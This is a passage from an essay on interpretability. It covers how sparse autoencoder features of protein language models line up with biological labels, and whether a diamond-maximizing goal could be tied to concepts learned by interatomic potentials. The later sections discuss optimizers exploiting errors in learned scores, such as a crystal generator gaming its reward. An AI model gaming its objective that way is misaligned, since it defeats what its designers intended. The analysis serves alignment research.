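Biologists label whole domains, which can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may respond to only a few positions. One of Simon and Zou's features is on at two positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In their test set, it was never on outside such a domain, so its precision was 1. But it covered only 1.1 percent of the amino acids in those domains, which gives

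F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. Recall and F1 both become 1. The correction is reasonable, but the feature still marks two positions that have no label of their own, and "tyrosine recombinase" describes where they occur.

Three other features respond to beta barrels, barrel-shaped proteins found in bacterial outer membranes. Their F1 scores for one particular kind, the TonB-dependent receptor, are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Suppose the dictionary contained only these three and the recombinase feature, and that they matched nothing else. The share called interpretable would be:

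| Concepts on the list | F1 above 0.5 | F1 above 0.7 | F1 above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinase and TonB-dependent barrel | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| TonB-dependent barrel only | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Recombinase only | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The network and its features are the same in all nine cases. The two lower-scoring barrel features respond to beta barrels in general, so they would probably score higher and get a more accurate name if the list included that broader concept.

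In practice, the overall match rate also depends heavily on what is on the list. With a standard TopK dictionary, Parsan and colleagues found features for 76 percent of the domains on their list but only 14 percent of the motifs, which are short functional patterns. Domains made up more than half of the list, and a higher proportion of motifs would have lowered the overall rate.

Simon and Zou left some of Swiss-Prot's categories out of their 433 concepts, including the parts of proteins that cross cell membranes, so a feature that detected those regions perfectly could still count as unlabeled. The omission may matter a lot, since about 12 percent of the features (1,938 of 16,384) in a dictionary for a newer protein model, ESMC-6B, fall under membrane association (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*). The language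 model GPT-5 wrote a description for every feature in that dictionary, so none is unlabeled by that standard.

The choice of dictionary also affects how many concepts are matched. In the smallest ESM2 network, Simon and Zou matched up to 143 of 433 concepts, while Parsan and colleagues matched 72 or 95 of 476, depending on the design of the autoencoder. Simon and Zou had trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one whose best features came closest to Swiss-Prot concepts, so their result is partly due to selecting for human concepts. The number of unmatched features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Adams and colleagues used 4,096 features for each layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM2, whereas *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* used 40,960 for the same network.

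### Four explanations for an unlabeled feature

A feature with no match could have any of these explanations, and each suggests a different test:

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Biologists know the concept, but it is missing from the list or from some database entries | Look for it in other databases, and check whether they confirm the apparent false positives |
| It reflects biology that nobody has described | See whether evolution has conserved the marked positions in related proteins, then mutate them in the laboratory |
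| It is an artifact of the dictionary | Retrain with other seeds, and train a dictionary on an untrained network |
| It is a distinction that only this network needs | Show that the network uses it, then look for it in other networks |

Missing labels explain some of the features that match no known label. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Individual database entries also have gaps. A feature for the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes, was strongly active in one protein that lacked the annotation, and InterPro confirmed that the protein contains the motif. InterPro also confirmed a missing annotation for a feature that detects a domain of protein-cutting enzymes. These last two features already had labels, so they show that F1 can understate how well a feature matches its label, not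 that an unlabeled feature represents a new concept.

The evidence for undescribed biology is weaker. Adams and colleagues found a feature that responds mainly to runs of the amino acid alanine and helps predict whether a protein sits in a membrane. Alanine's role in membrane proteins is unclear. They suggest that the feature could reflect an unknown mechanism, biased training data, or limitations of the autoencoder or ESM2. Alanine readily forms helices and is mildly hydrophobic, so the feature may just be a crude sign of a helix that crosses the membrane.

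Conservation is a useful first test because evolution tends to preserve positions that matter to a protein's function. But the network was trained to fill in missing letters in sequences that evolution produced, so the test isn't independent of that training. Conserved positions are the easiest to fill in, so a network would learn them even if it learned nothing about their function.

Laboratory measurements are a better check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares labeled features with experiments that measure the effects of many mutations. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a labeled feature at more positions, even though the autoencoder had no access to the measurements. Researchers could run the same comparison on unlabeled features. If silencing one of them predicted loss of function that the labeled features missed, it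 would be a much stronger candidate for new biology than the alanine feature.

### Features from untrained networks

Requiring a feature to recur across random seeds may be too strict a test for artifacts. In general language models, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) could match fewer than 4 percent of features between autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. If protein dictionaries are similar, this test would reject most of the labeled features too. A fairer test would ask whether unlabeled features recur less often than labeled ones.

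Comparison with untrained networks raises a different problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to identify the words where the feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

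This can happen because even a random network gives the same word a similar embedding each time. A feature can then respond to a single word, and a description that names the word will predict it well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random copies stayed tied to one or a few words, while those from trained models spread over more words in later layers. The result also depends on the method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a different search method and found no features in two untrained language models and one in a third. That feature grouped words with no common meaning.

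Simon and Zou ran a protein version of this control by shuffling the weights of ESM2 and training new autoencoders on the shuffled model. Hundreds of features still matched individual amino acids, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The control is more informative for proteins than for language, because a feature that detects a single word such as "photosynthesis" can look like a concept detector, whereas a feature that detects one of the twenty amino acids could hardly be mistaken for a domain detector.

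The control shows that the labeled features don't come from the input alone, but it doesn't settle whether the unlabeled ones do. Simon and Zou asked Claude to describe 1,200 randomly chosen features and then to predict, from its descriptions, how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot, so many unlabeled features seem to follow patterns that Claude can describe in biological terms. But Simon and Zou report no such test on the shuffled network, and Heap and colleagues' results show why one is needed. If descriptions of the shuffled network's features predicted activation nearly as well, the 0.72 correlation would be little evidence about what ESM2 had learned.

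### Unlabeled features that affect predictions

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues used Adams and colleagues' dictionaries to find which features ESM2 depends on to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. They hid much of the sequence of MetXA, a bacterial enzyme. Revealing two more amino acids raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. They then ran ESM2 on the more complete sequence but reset one feature, at one position, to its value on the less complete sequence. If the score fell, ESM2's prediction had depended on that feature at that position.

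About 0.02 percent of all feature-position pairs were enough to keep 70 percent of the contact score. The features that Nainani and colleagues could name worked in two steps. Features in an early layer respond to short patterns. One, for example, activates two positions before an isoleucine. Features in later layers respond to particular domains. When the researchers reset an early feature and passed on only its effect on a later one, the contact score changed, so the domain features depend on the pattern features. The researchers found the same two steps in a second protein. Across a wide range of other proteins, about three quarters of the domain features separated proteins with the domain from those without it almost perfectly.

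These named features affect the model's prediction, which matching them against a list of labels can't show. But in the three layers they analyzed for MetXA, the researchers could name only 23 of the 91 feature–position pairs in the smallest sets that preserved the score. The other 68 also affected the prediction, so it would be a mistake to treat unlabeled features as noise.

The features' names may not describe exactly what they detect. MetXA has an AB-hydrolase domain, and one of the pairs in layer 8 matched it. Removing that pair eliminated 9.5 percent of the score that the layer's features had to explain. Four other pairs were named for domains that MetXA lacks, and removing all four eliminated 38 percent, so on average each mattered about as much as the correctly named pair. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the network checks the protein against related folds. Another possibility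 is that these features detect something several folds have in common, and that their names describe only the proteins in which they are strongest.

The feature that activates two positions before an isoleucine is a good candidate for a distinction that only a network needs. Its description is clear and the network uses it, but no biologist would list it as a concept. Features like this add distinctions to a model's ontology that people don't use but can understand, much as a chemical language model needs features for parentheses. Researchers would have to look for this feature in protein models with a different design to find out whether it is specific to ESM2.

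A dictionary also leaves out some information. In the second protein, the part of layer 8 that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct was enough to bring the contact score to 0.59, about the level the researchers required of a complete circuit. A full account of what the network uses would need to include this remainder as well as the unlabeled features.

Features can also be useful before anyone names them. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) trained a generator to produce sequences that activate 30 features, chosen because they are common in proteins from a particular part of the cell. For the nucleolus, a structure inside the cell nucleus, a separate network's score for the intended location rose from 0.14 to 0.99. With 30 random features it reached only 0.17, although the comparison is a little uneven because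 the random sets were harder to activate fully. The method failed for another structure, the P-body, where the score fell from 0.17 to 0.05.

### Families or general concepts

A feature can match a label and affect predictions but still apply only to proteins like those in the training data. Adams and colleagues found many features that are strongly active in just one protein family. One responds to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, but hardly at all to similar helices in other proteins. Dictionaries contained more of these family-specific features when they were larger or allowed fewer features to be active at a time.

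Adams and colleagues found general features for helices in ESM2, but the network also seems to have memorized protein families. They cite earlier evidence that protein language models store common sequence patterns and not the physics of folding.

Family features do not necessarily count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Proteins in a family resemble each other because they descend from a common ancestor, and knowing the family explains much of why distant parts of a sequence tend to occur together. Family membership is therefore a fairly good candidate for a natural latent. However, it is a fact about evolution, so a network that relies on it may do badly on an artificial protein with no relatives.

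Hu and colleagues tested whether ESMC's features carry over to unfamiliar enzymes. Biochemists sort enzymes into seven broad classes by the type of reaction they catalyze, and then into subclasses. The researchers left out one subclass at a time, trained a simple classifier on the rest, and used it to predict the broad class of the left-out enzymes. The classifier was right 47.7 percent of the time using the features and 26.6 percent using three-letter fragments of the sequence. Random guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time.

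So the features contain more than memorized subclasses. But they could still reflect memorized families, because enzymes in different subclasses can share an ancestor and a fold. A stricter test would leave out every enzyme with a related fold. Accuracy ranged from 68 percent for hydrolases, many of which have similar catalytic machinery, to 23 percent for isomerases, which Hu and colleagues note have only a type of reaction in common. The features seem to follow catalytic machinery more closely than the biochemists' classification.

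A feature's label can fit some organisms but not others. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, linked one of its features to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* tested the feature on a new set of genomes and found that it marked prophages cleanly in some but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others.

### What the overlap with human labels supports

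One way to get more matches is to supply the labels during training. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses biological annotations to guide the dictionary, partly by forcing particular features to be active, so that each chosen feature stands for one concept. This could be a good way to locate a known concept, but as with the atom labels that Shimamura and Nomura gave Allegro, the matches aren't evidence that the network learned the concept unaided. The number of unlabeled features is also less meaningful, since the researchers chose in advance which features would have labels.

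The dictionaries trained without labels provide stronger evidence for natural abstractions. ESM2 was never given domain boundaries, yet individual features match many of them, and the matches disappear when the weights are shuffled. Parsan and colleagues also found many more human concepts in the three-billion-parameter network than in the smallest one, using dictionaries of the same size. We would expect this if better models came closer to human concepts. But most of the gain was in domains, where TopK coverage rose from 28 to 76 percent, compared with 8 to 14 percent for motifs. A larger network might show the same pattern if it had just memorized more protein families.

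Skeptics are right that the overlap is far from complete and that some features outside it affect predictions. But these features aren't yet evidence of an alien ontology, because they include known structures missing from the list, fragments of labeled domains and simple patterns of letters. Stronger evidence would be unlabeled features that recur in separately trained networks, don't appear in untrained ones, affect predictions, and still have no good description after biologists have compared them with much broader lists. The 68 unnamed pairs in MetXA would be a sensible place to start, since they already meet one of these conditions.

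## Whether a goal such as making diamond could be tied to a learned concept

To apply Yudkowsky's definition of diamond, a system has to recognize carbon atoms and covalent bonds, and count four bonds per atom. An interatomic potential receives the element of every atom as input, and a probe can read bond strength from its embeddings. Someone could therefore build a measure of diamond from existing parts and tell a planner to maximize it.

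### A diamond score

Take a pretrained Allegro network, which computes an embedding xᵢⱼ for every pair of nearby atoms. For each pair of carbon atoms, a linear probe trained on calculated bond strengths gives a predicted strength:

ŝᵢⱼ = w·xᵢⱼ + b

Choose a cutoff τ, and treat the two atoms as bonded if ŝᵢⱼ is at least τ. Then find how many bonded carbon partners each carbon atom has, and count the carbon atoms with exactly four:

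nᵢ = number of carbon atoms j with ŝᵢⱼ ≥ τ

D = number of carbon atoms i with nᵢ = 4

D is the diamond score. The planner, a program that compares possible actions, would choose the action with the highest expected D.

The score can't be more accurate than the probe, and a planner will consider structures that differ from the probe's training data. In *ML-COHP*, Alekseev, Chepkasov and Kvashnin (2026) report what is, to their knowledge, the first test of a model of this kind of bond strength on structures absent from its training set. They trained a small neural network to predict bond strength from frozen MACE embeddings, the distance between the two atoms and their elements. They trained it on 1,246 disordered snapshots of a boride with up to five metals, simulated at 3,000 to 6,000 kelvins. On relaxed grain boundaries, where crystals with different orientations meet, the predictions were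 typically within 0.06 electronvolts (eV) of the full calculation. The predictions took about a second, compared with 5 to 51 hours for the full calculation.

This is encouraging because a probe for diamond would also have to work on arrangements that were not in its training data. But the training and test structures contained the same elements, and the hot snapshots probably covered most of the distances found in the cooler crystals. With only two training snapshots, the neural network alone did worse on the ordered crystals than guessing the average. Alekseev and colleagues made the model usable with so little data by adding a formula for how bond strength falls with distance, so people supplied part of the concept.

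### Retargeting a search

The idea of giving a planner a concept found inside a network comes from Wentworth, whose *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposed to "just retarget the search". If an AI has an internal concept matching what its designers want, and an internal search process that can pursue many different goals, the designers would locate both and set the search to pursue the concept. Wentworth expects this to be more like writing the goal in the AI's own conceptual language than picking a concept from a list. The diamond score works this way, combining element, bond strength and a count, so the network doesn't need a single feature for diamond.

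If the method worked, designers would not have to hope that training happened to produce the right goal, but they would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous and a target might stop working when the AI's ontology changed.

Some readers doubted that a trained system's search could be redirected at all. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one pointed out that the chess program Stockfish is fast because it has specialized ways of judging which moves are likely to win, and these would be of little use if its new goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Another commenter replied that a search can produce shortcuts for a new goal by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance,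 which is a useful guide between any two points. This dispute does not apply to an interatomic potential, because it has no internal search. Chemists attach a separate search program, and many of these programs accept any score.

Chemistry also seems well protected from changes in theories of deeper physics. Breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes about 3.6 eV, while raising a carbon-12 nucleus to its first excited state takes about 4.4 million eV. In ordinary chemistry, the inside of the nucleus therefore stays fixed, and the nucleus affects the electrons almost entirely through its charge and position. The discovery that protons consist of quarks didn't change which atoms in a diamond chemists considered bonded. A future theory that replaced quarks with something else would still have to predict nearly the same bond energies.

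Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification covers several problems that vary widely in difficulty. Moving from atomic to subatomic theory is a change of granularity, in which a model describes the same environment in more detail. Such changes can be easy or extremely hard. The difference in energy scale is a good reason to count this change as one of the easier ones, at least for ordinary matter, because each carbon atom in the old theory corresponds to one six-proton nucleus and its electrons in the new one.

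### What the score would count

People have to choose the cutoff τ, but the choice hardly matters for ordinary diamond. Each atom has four neighbors at 1.54 ångströms and twelve more at 2.52 ångströms. If strength falls with distance as in the bond-valence formula, an atom's link to each of the twelve is about 7 percent as strong as a diamond bond. Any cutoff between 7 and 100 percent gives the right count of four bonds per atom, so diamond largely lacks the ambiguity about bonds found in crystals like LaRu₂P₂.

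However, a planner would also consider distorted carbon, for which the cutoff does matter. By the same formula, atoms up to 1.80 ångströms apart count as bonded if the cutoff is half the strength of a diamond bond, and atoms up to 2.39 ångströms apart do if it is a tenth. The relative rule that Al-Fahdi and colleagues tested, which puts the cutoff at 10 percent of the strongest bond, would be much worse. If every distance in a diamond were doubled, its atoms would be 3.1 ångströms apart and would barely interact, but each atom's interactions with its four nearest neighbors would still be the strongest in the crystal. All four neighbors would therefore count as bonded, and the score would be the same as for real diamond.

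The definition itself also covers more than diamond:

| Material | Carbon partners of each carbon atom | Share of carbon atoms counted |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond (interior) | 4 | 100% |
| Lonsdaleite | 4 | 100% |
| Graphite | 3 | 0% |
| Silicon carbide | 0 (all four partners are silicon) | 0% |
| Neopentane | 4 for the central atom, 1 for the others | 20% |

Defining diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms would also cover atoms in other substances. Lonsdaleite, another form of carbon, has the same four bonds per atom as diamond, but its layers are stacked in a different order. Some amorphous carbon films, which have no regular crystal structure, also consist mostly of carbon atoms bonded to four others. In neopentane, a small hydrocarbon that boils at about 10 °C, one of the five carbon atoms fits the definition.

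Even a perfect probe would give all of these results, because they follow from the definition. A maximizer would not choose neopentane, in which only one carbon atom in five meets the definition, but it would have no reason to prefer diamond to lonsdaleite. Designers who cared about the difference could add a condition on more distant neighbors. In diamond, the other bonds at the two ends of each carbon-carbon bond are staggered, whereas in lonsdaleite they line up for one bond in four. But the designers would have to know that lonsdaleite exists to add that condition, and the planner might find other four-bonded forms of carbon that nobody has thought of.

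Isotopes cause a different problem because interatomic potentials don't represent nuclear mass. These potentials approximate Born–Oppenheimer energies, as Creed and colleagues explain. With the nuclei fixed in place, the energy depends on their charges and positions but not on their masses. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 therefore have identical inputs, embeddings and energies in the network. Simulation programs take the masses from a separate table when they calculate motion from forces.

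Yudkowsky's definition includes every isotope of carbon, so the score happens to treat them correctly. But carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years, so after that time half the atoms in a carbon-14 diamond would be nitrogen. The potential could not predict this because it keeps each atom's element fixed.

For the same reason, a planner that relied on the potential could only rearrange existing carbon. Carbon makes up well under 1 percent of ordinary matter by mass, so an agent trying to make as much diamond as physically possible would produce more carbon by nuclear fusion. The potential has no representation of fusion or of nuclei with parts. It has never gone through the shift from atoms to nuclei in Arbital's thought experiment, so its stable treatment of carbon is no evidence that a learned concept would survive that shift.

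### Optimizing a reading that is almost right

A probe that explains 95 percent of the variation in bond strength sounds accurate enough to optimize, and under favorable assumptions it is. Suppose that each candidate structure has a true score T and that the planner sees a reading

R = T + ε

where T and the error ε are independent, have an average of zero and follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions). The expected true score is then

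E[T | R] = ρR, with ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(ε))

The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in the readings that comes from real differences, and it equals the squared correlation between the reading and the true score. With a reliability of 0.95, a structure with a reading of 4 has an expected true score of 3.8. Linear regression already makes this correction on data like its training data, so the readings from a well-fitted probe would not need the 5 percent reduction.

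In this model, searching through more candidates doesn't make the expected result worse. The best reading among a million candidates is about 4.86 standard deviations above average, and the expected true score of that candidate is 4.62. A planner that selected on the true scores would get 4.74, so the error lowers the expected score by only 0.12.

Now suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is a strange structure, unlike anything used to test the probe. In these structures the reading has nothing to do with the true score, which averages zero, and the readings are spread ten times as widely:

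| Candidates searched | Best reading among ordinary structures | Chance that the planner picks a strange structure | Expected true score of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | about 30% | about 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | nearly 100% | about 0 |

Ordinary testing would barely detect the strange structures. Even if a test set included them in the right proportion, the squared correlation would only fall from 0.95 to 0.94. But a million candidates include about 100 of them, and the highest reading among these is about 25. The probe therefore helps in a modest search, but a powerful search mainly finds structures that the probe gets wrong.

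Probes for molecular properties can fail in ways that ordinary testing misses. When Stepurko and Laulainen rotated the crystals, their crystal-symmetry probe did worse than a prediction from the formula alone. A planner that chose options by the probe's output could exploit such failures without deliberately looking for them, as long as its options included cases where the probe was wrong.

### What searches have found in practice

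None of the experiments so far has used a planner to maximize a probe for bond strength. But researchers have run searches against the energies that interatomic potentials predict, and these searches have found errors of this kind.

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a generator to propose stable new crystals. The reward depended partly on how far a crystal's energy, as predicted by the potential UMA, lay above or below that of the lowest-energy combination of known competing substances. At first the reward for low energies had no limit, and the generator moved into a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions whose energies UMA underestimated by a wide margin and for which the database contained few competitors.

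The researchers then gave all crystals at or below the competitors' energy the same reward. The generator moved to other compositions with few known competitors, where that level was easy to reach. When they excluded such cases from the reward calculation, the generator moved further into that region, because nothing there could be penalized. Most of the growth came from structures made of a single element, which eventually made up 53.5 percent of the apparent successes. These included magnesium in an unusual packing, which the benchmark counted as a new material.

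A better potential would have helped with the lithium–oxygen crystals, which scored well because of errors in a learned quantity. It would not have helped with the magnesium structures, which met the definition of success in an unintended way, much as lonsdaleite fits the definition of diamond.

After the researchers penalized single-element structures, the success rate was 45.5 percent, compared with 13.4 percent before training. Density functional theory (DFT) is the quantum-mechanical method that the potential approximates, and DFT calculations confirmed 63 of 67 predictions of stability in regions with enough known competitors. Prakash and colleagues show that optimizing against a learned energy can work well if people inspect the results and correct the reward each time. A powerful diamond maximizer might not leave time for several rounds of correction.

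The diamond score already has a limit like the one they added, since each carbon atom can count only once. False diamond could never score higher than real diamond made from the same carbon, but it could be easier to make. Real diamond takes high pressure or slow growth from a gas, so a planner with limited time and energy would choose any easier-to-make arrangement in which the probe wrongly detected four bonds.

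Requiring several potentials to agree would not necessarily prevent this. Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, used twelve potentials to search for the most stable structures of inorganic compounds. The accepted structure of silver perchlorate, AgClO₄, contains chlorine atoms surrounded by four oxygens. All twelve potentials calculated false structures containing O₂ molecules to be more stable, eleven of them by 157 to 221 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom and the twelfth by about 10 eV per atom. For the other compounds, the usual error in ranking competing structures was between 3 and 22 meV per atom.

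The potentials had different architectures but probably shared a gap in their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues saw similar agreement on unfamiliar molecules and attributed it to missing information rather than shared knowledge. Marcial and colleagues think that adding examples of molecular oxygen would fix the problem. Most of their other searches succeeded, and one found a form of MgB₃C₃ that was more stable than the previously known forms under every version of DFT they tried.

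Even if a potential reproduced its training calculations perfectly, a search could still exploit errors in the calculations themselves. For Na₂CN₂, the searches found a structure that the standard version of DFT favored by 1.9 meV per atom, but every other version tested disfavored it by 16 to 56 meV per atom. The potentials had accurately learned what was probably an error in the standard version. A diamond probe would likewise inherit any errors in the program that calculated its bond strengths.

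Better test scores don't guarantee fewer false structures. Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, explored the possible shapes of six small molecules by rotating parts of them around their bonds. Every learned potential they tested had stable but unphysical structures, in which the pattern of bonds had changed or a hydrogen atom had more than one bond. An older approximate quantum method, GFN2-xTB, had none. The researchers then trained three of the architectures on extra data from the paths between stable shapes. Energy errors fell at the true stable shapes and the transition states between them, but the number of unphysical structures rose.

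One remedy is to search for the errors before a planner finds them. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, optimized structures until the potential's estimated error reached a chosen level, then used such structures for further training. For liquid water and for water in a porous material, this gave stable potentials with hundreds of training structures instead of the usual thousands. One could do the same for the diamond score by searching for carbon structures on which several bond probes disagree, calculating their true bond strengths and retraining. This would make the score harder to exploit, but it depends on estimating errors well for unfamiliar structures. It would probably miss cases like silver perchlorate, where the models are wrong in the same way.

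### From a list of atoms to a model of the world

An interatomic potential takes a list of atoms and their positions as input, but an agent in the world has to infer what is there from cameras and other instruments. It would also plan mostly in terms of larger things, such as mines, presses and electricity supplies. Twelve grams of diamond contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, far too many to pass through a neural network one by one.

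According to Arbital, such an agent would need a multi-level map. The agent would know that an airplane consists of atoms, but would think about wings when working on aerodynamics and about atoms only when doing chemistry. Similarly, a diamond maximizer with a multi-level map might represent a warehouse as containing "500 kilograms of diamond" without representing any of the carbon atoms. Arbital says nobody had proposed a formal way to do probability theory with such maps, even given unlimited computing power.

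The potential could still be useful as a checker. The agent could predict the atomic structure of a small sample of what a plan would produce, and the diamond score could be applied to that sample. But the planner could then also exploit the step that turns a plan into atomic positions. If the agent's model wrongly predicted that a cheap process produced diamond, the potential would receive the coordinates of a perfect diamond and correctly give them a high score.

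The evidence from molecular models therefore covers only a small part of the agent's world model. It suggests that, given the correct atoms and their positions, a probe can often identify which atoms are bonded. It doesn't show how to find representations of atoms in a model that learned from pictures and text, or how to connect them to the larger objects the agent reasons about.

### Carrying the goal into a new model

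Even a goal correctly tied to one model would need to be carried over when the agent replaced that model. One way to do this is de Blanc's map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. De Blanc assumes that each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action a, a table Tᵃ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

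A good map should depend on how the models behave and not on what anyone has named their states. If the models have identical structure, it should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should do so approximately. De Blanc therefore looks for φ and a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse, that make these approximations as close as possible:

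T₁ᵃ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ᵃ φ  and  A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

T₀ᵃ ≈ φ T₁ᵃ φ⁻¹  and  A₀ ≈ A₁ φ⁻¹

Reading the first expression from right to left, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states t:

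U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t)

In the corridor example, the agent's goal was at the right-hand end, which φ matched almost perfectly. If the goal had instead been the second of the four old locations, the second of the five new locations would have had a utility of 1 and the middle one 0.503, because φ treated the middle one as an almost even mixture of two old locations. A similar map for diamond might give carbon atoms that were halfway to having four bonds about half the utility of diamond, whether or not the designers wanted that.

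A map learned between two neural networks could play the role of φ. Suppose that P is a linear map from the new network's embeddings to the old network's. The old bond probe then applies to a new embedding x′ as

ŝ′ = w·(Px′) + b

This is the stitching test from the comparisons between models, in which Stepurko and Laulainen found that a probe for crystal stability kept most of its accuracy. Unlike de Blanc's method, stitching is practical for trained networks, because it needs only embeddings of the same atoms from both networks. It may well be good enough for switching from one interatomic potential to another on familiar materials.

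Repeated changes would be harder. If each new map preserved 95 percent of the reading's reliability and the errors were independent, about 60 percent would remain after ten changes. Keeping the original labeled structures and fitting a new probe to each network would avoid this accumulation. Nobody has tested what happens when a planner optimizes a translated reading, which lets it exploit errors in the map as well as in the probe.

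A shift from atoms to nuclei is a more serious test. The old model has only one kind of carbon, so a map like φ would send both carbon-12 and carbon-14 to it. Both isotopes would then count as carbon without the agent asking the designers whether they should. Arbital suggests that an agent should refer such ambiguous cases to its programmers.

De Blanc's φ also has to translate every new state into some mixture of old ones, even when none of them fits, because its probabilities add up to 1. For example, matter crushed to the density of a white dwarf has carbon nuclei but no chemical bonds, and a model of ordinary chemistry has no state for it. φ would still map it to whatever old state seemed closest, which might be diamond. Adding an "unknown" state with zero utility would be safer. Prakash and colleagues' experience suggests that scoring such cases as zero is better than leaving them out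 of the calculation, because the generator drifted toward cases that could not lower its score.

Another option is to find the target again in each new model instead of translating the old goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining a utility function through specifications that the agent matches to objects in the environment model it learns. Arbital gives a chemical version, in which a program searches for things made of six each of three kinds of part and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The bonding pattern alone would also fit silicon, which has the same crystal structure as diamond, and requiring six each of protons, neutrons and electrons would pick out carbon-12 but miss carbon-14. Someone also has to understand the new model well enough to know what would count as a part or a bond in it.

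### Whether chemistry only moves the problem

Critics can argue that a chemical definition merely replaces one identification problem with another, because the designers must now find "carbon atom" and "bond" inside the agent's model instead of "diamond". A precise definition doesn't show how the agent represents either of them. The diamond score appears to avoid this difficulty only because people supply an interatomic potential with labeled atoms. Insulation from deeper physics also would not help with the earlier changes of representation that Arbital expects.

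One reply, suggested by the Arbital commenter, is that whatever first taught the system the concept could keep teaching it. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but thinks diamond maximization is a strange way to describe it. In chemistry, continued teaching would mean calculating bond strengths for new structures and retraining the probe on each new model. That should work wherever chemists can supply correct labels. It would give much less protection in the unfamiliar structures where a planner would look for high scores, because people might not know which structures to label or whether their calculations were reliable there.

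Still, moving the problem can make it easier. Nuclear charge is among the most clearly defined concepts in chemistry, and almost every chemical prediction depends on it. An accurate atomic-scale model of matter is therefore much more likely to contain an equivalent of nuclear charge than an equivalent of "diamond", a category that people may or may not extend to lonsdaleite. If designers could recover the charges and positions of nuclei from an agent's model, they could calculate the bonds with quantum mechanics, and the agent would not need a concept of bonds. The critics' objection would then apply mainly to the step of connecting the agent's camera input and larger-scale concepts to those nuclei. The molecular models skip this step because people give them the atoms.
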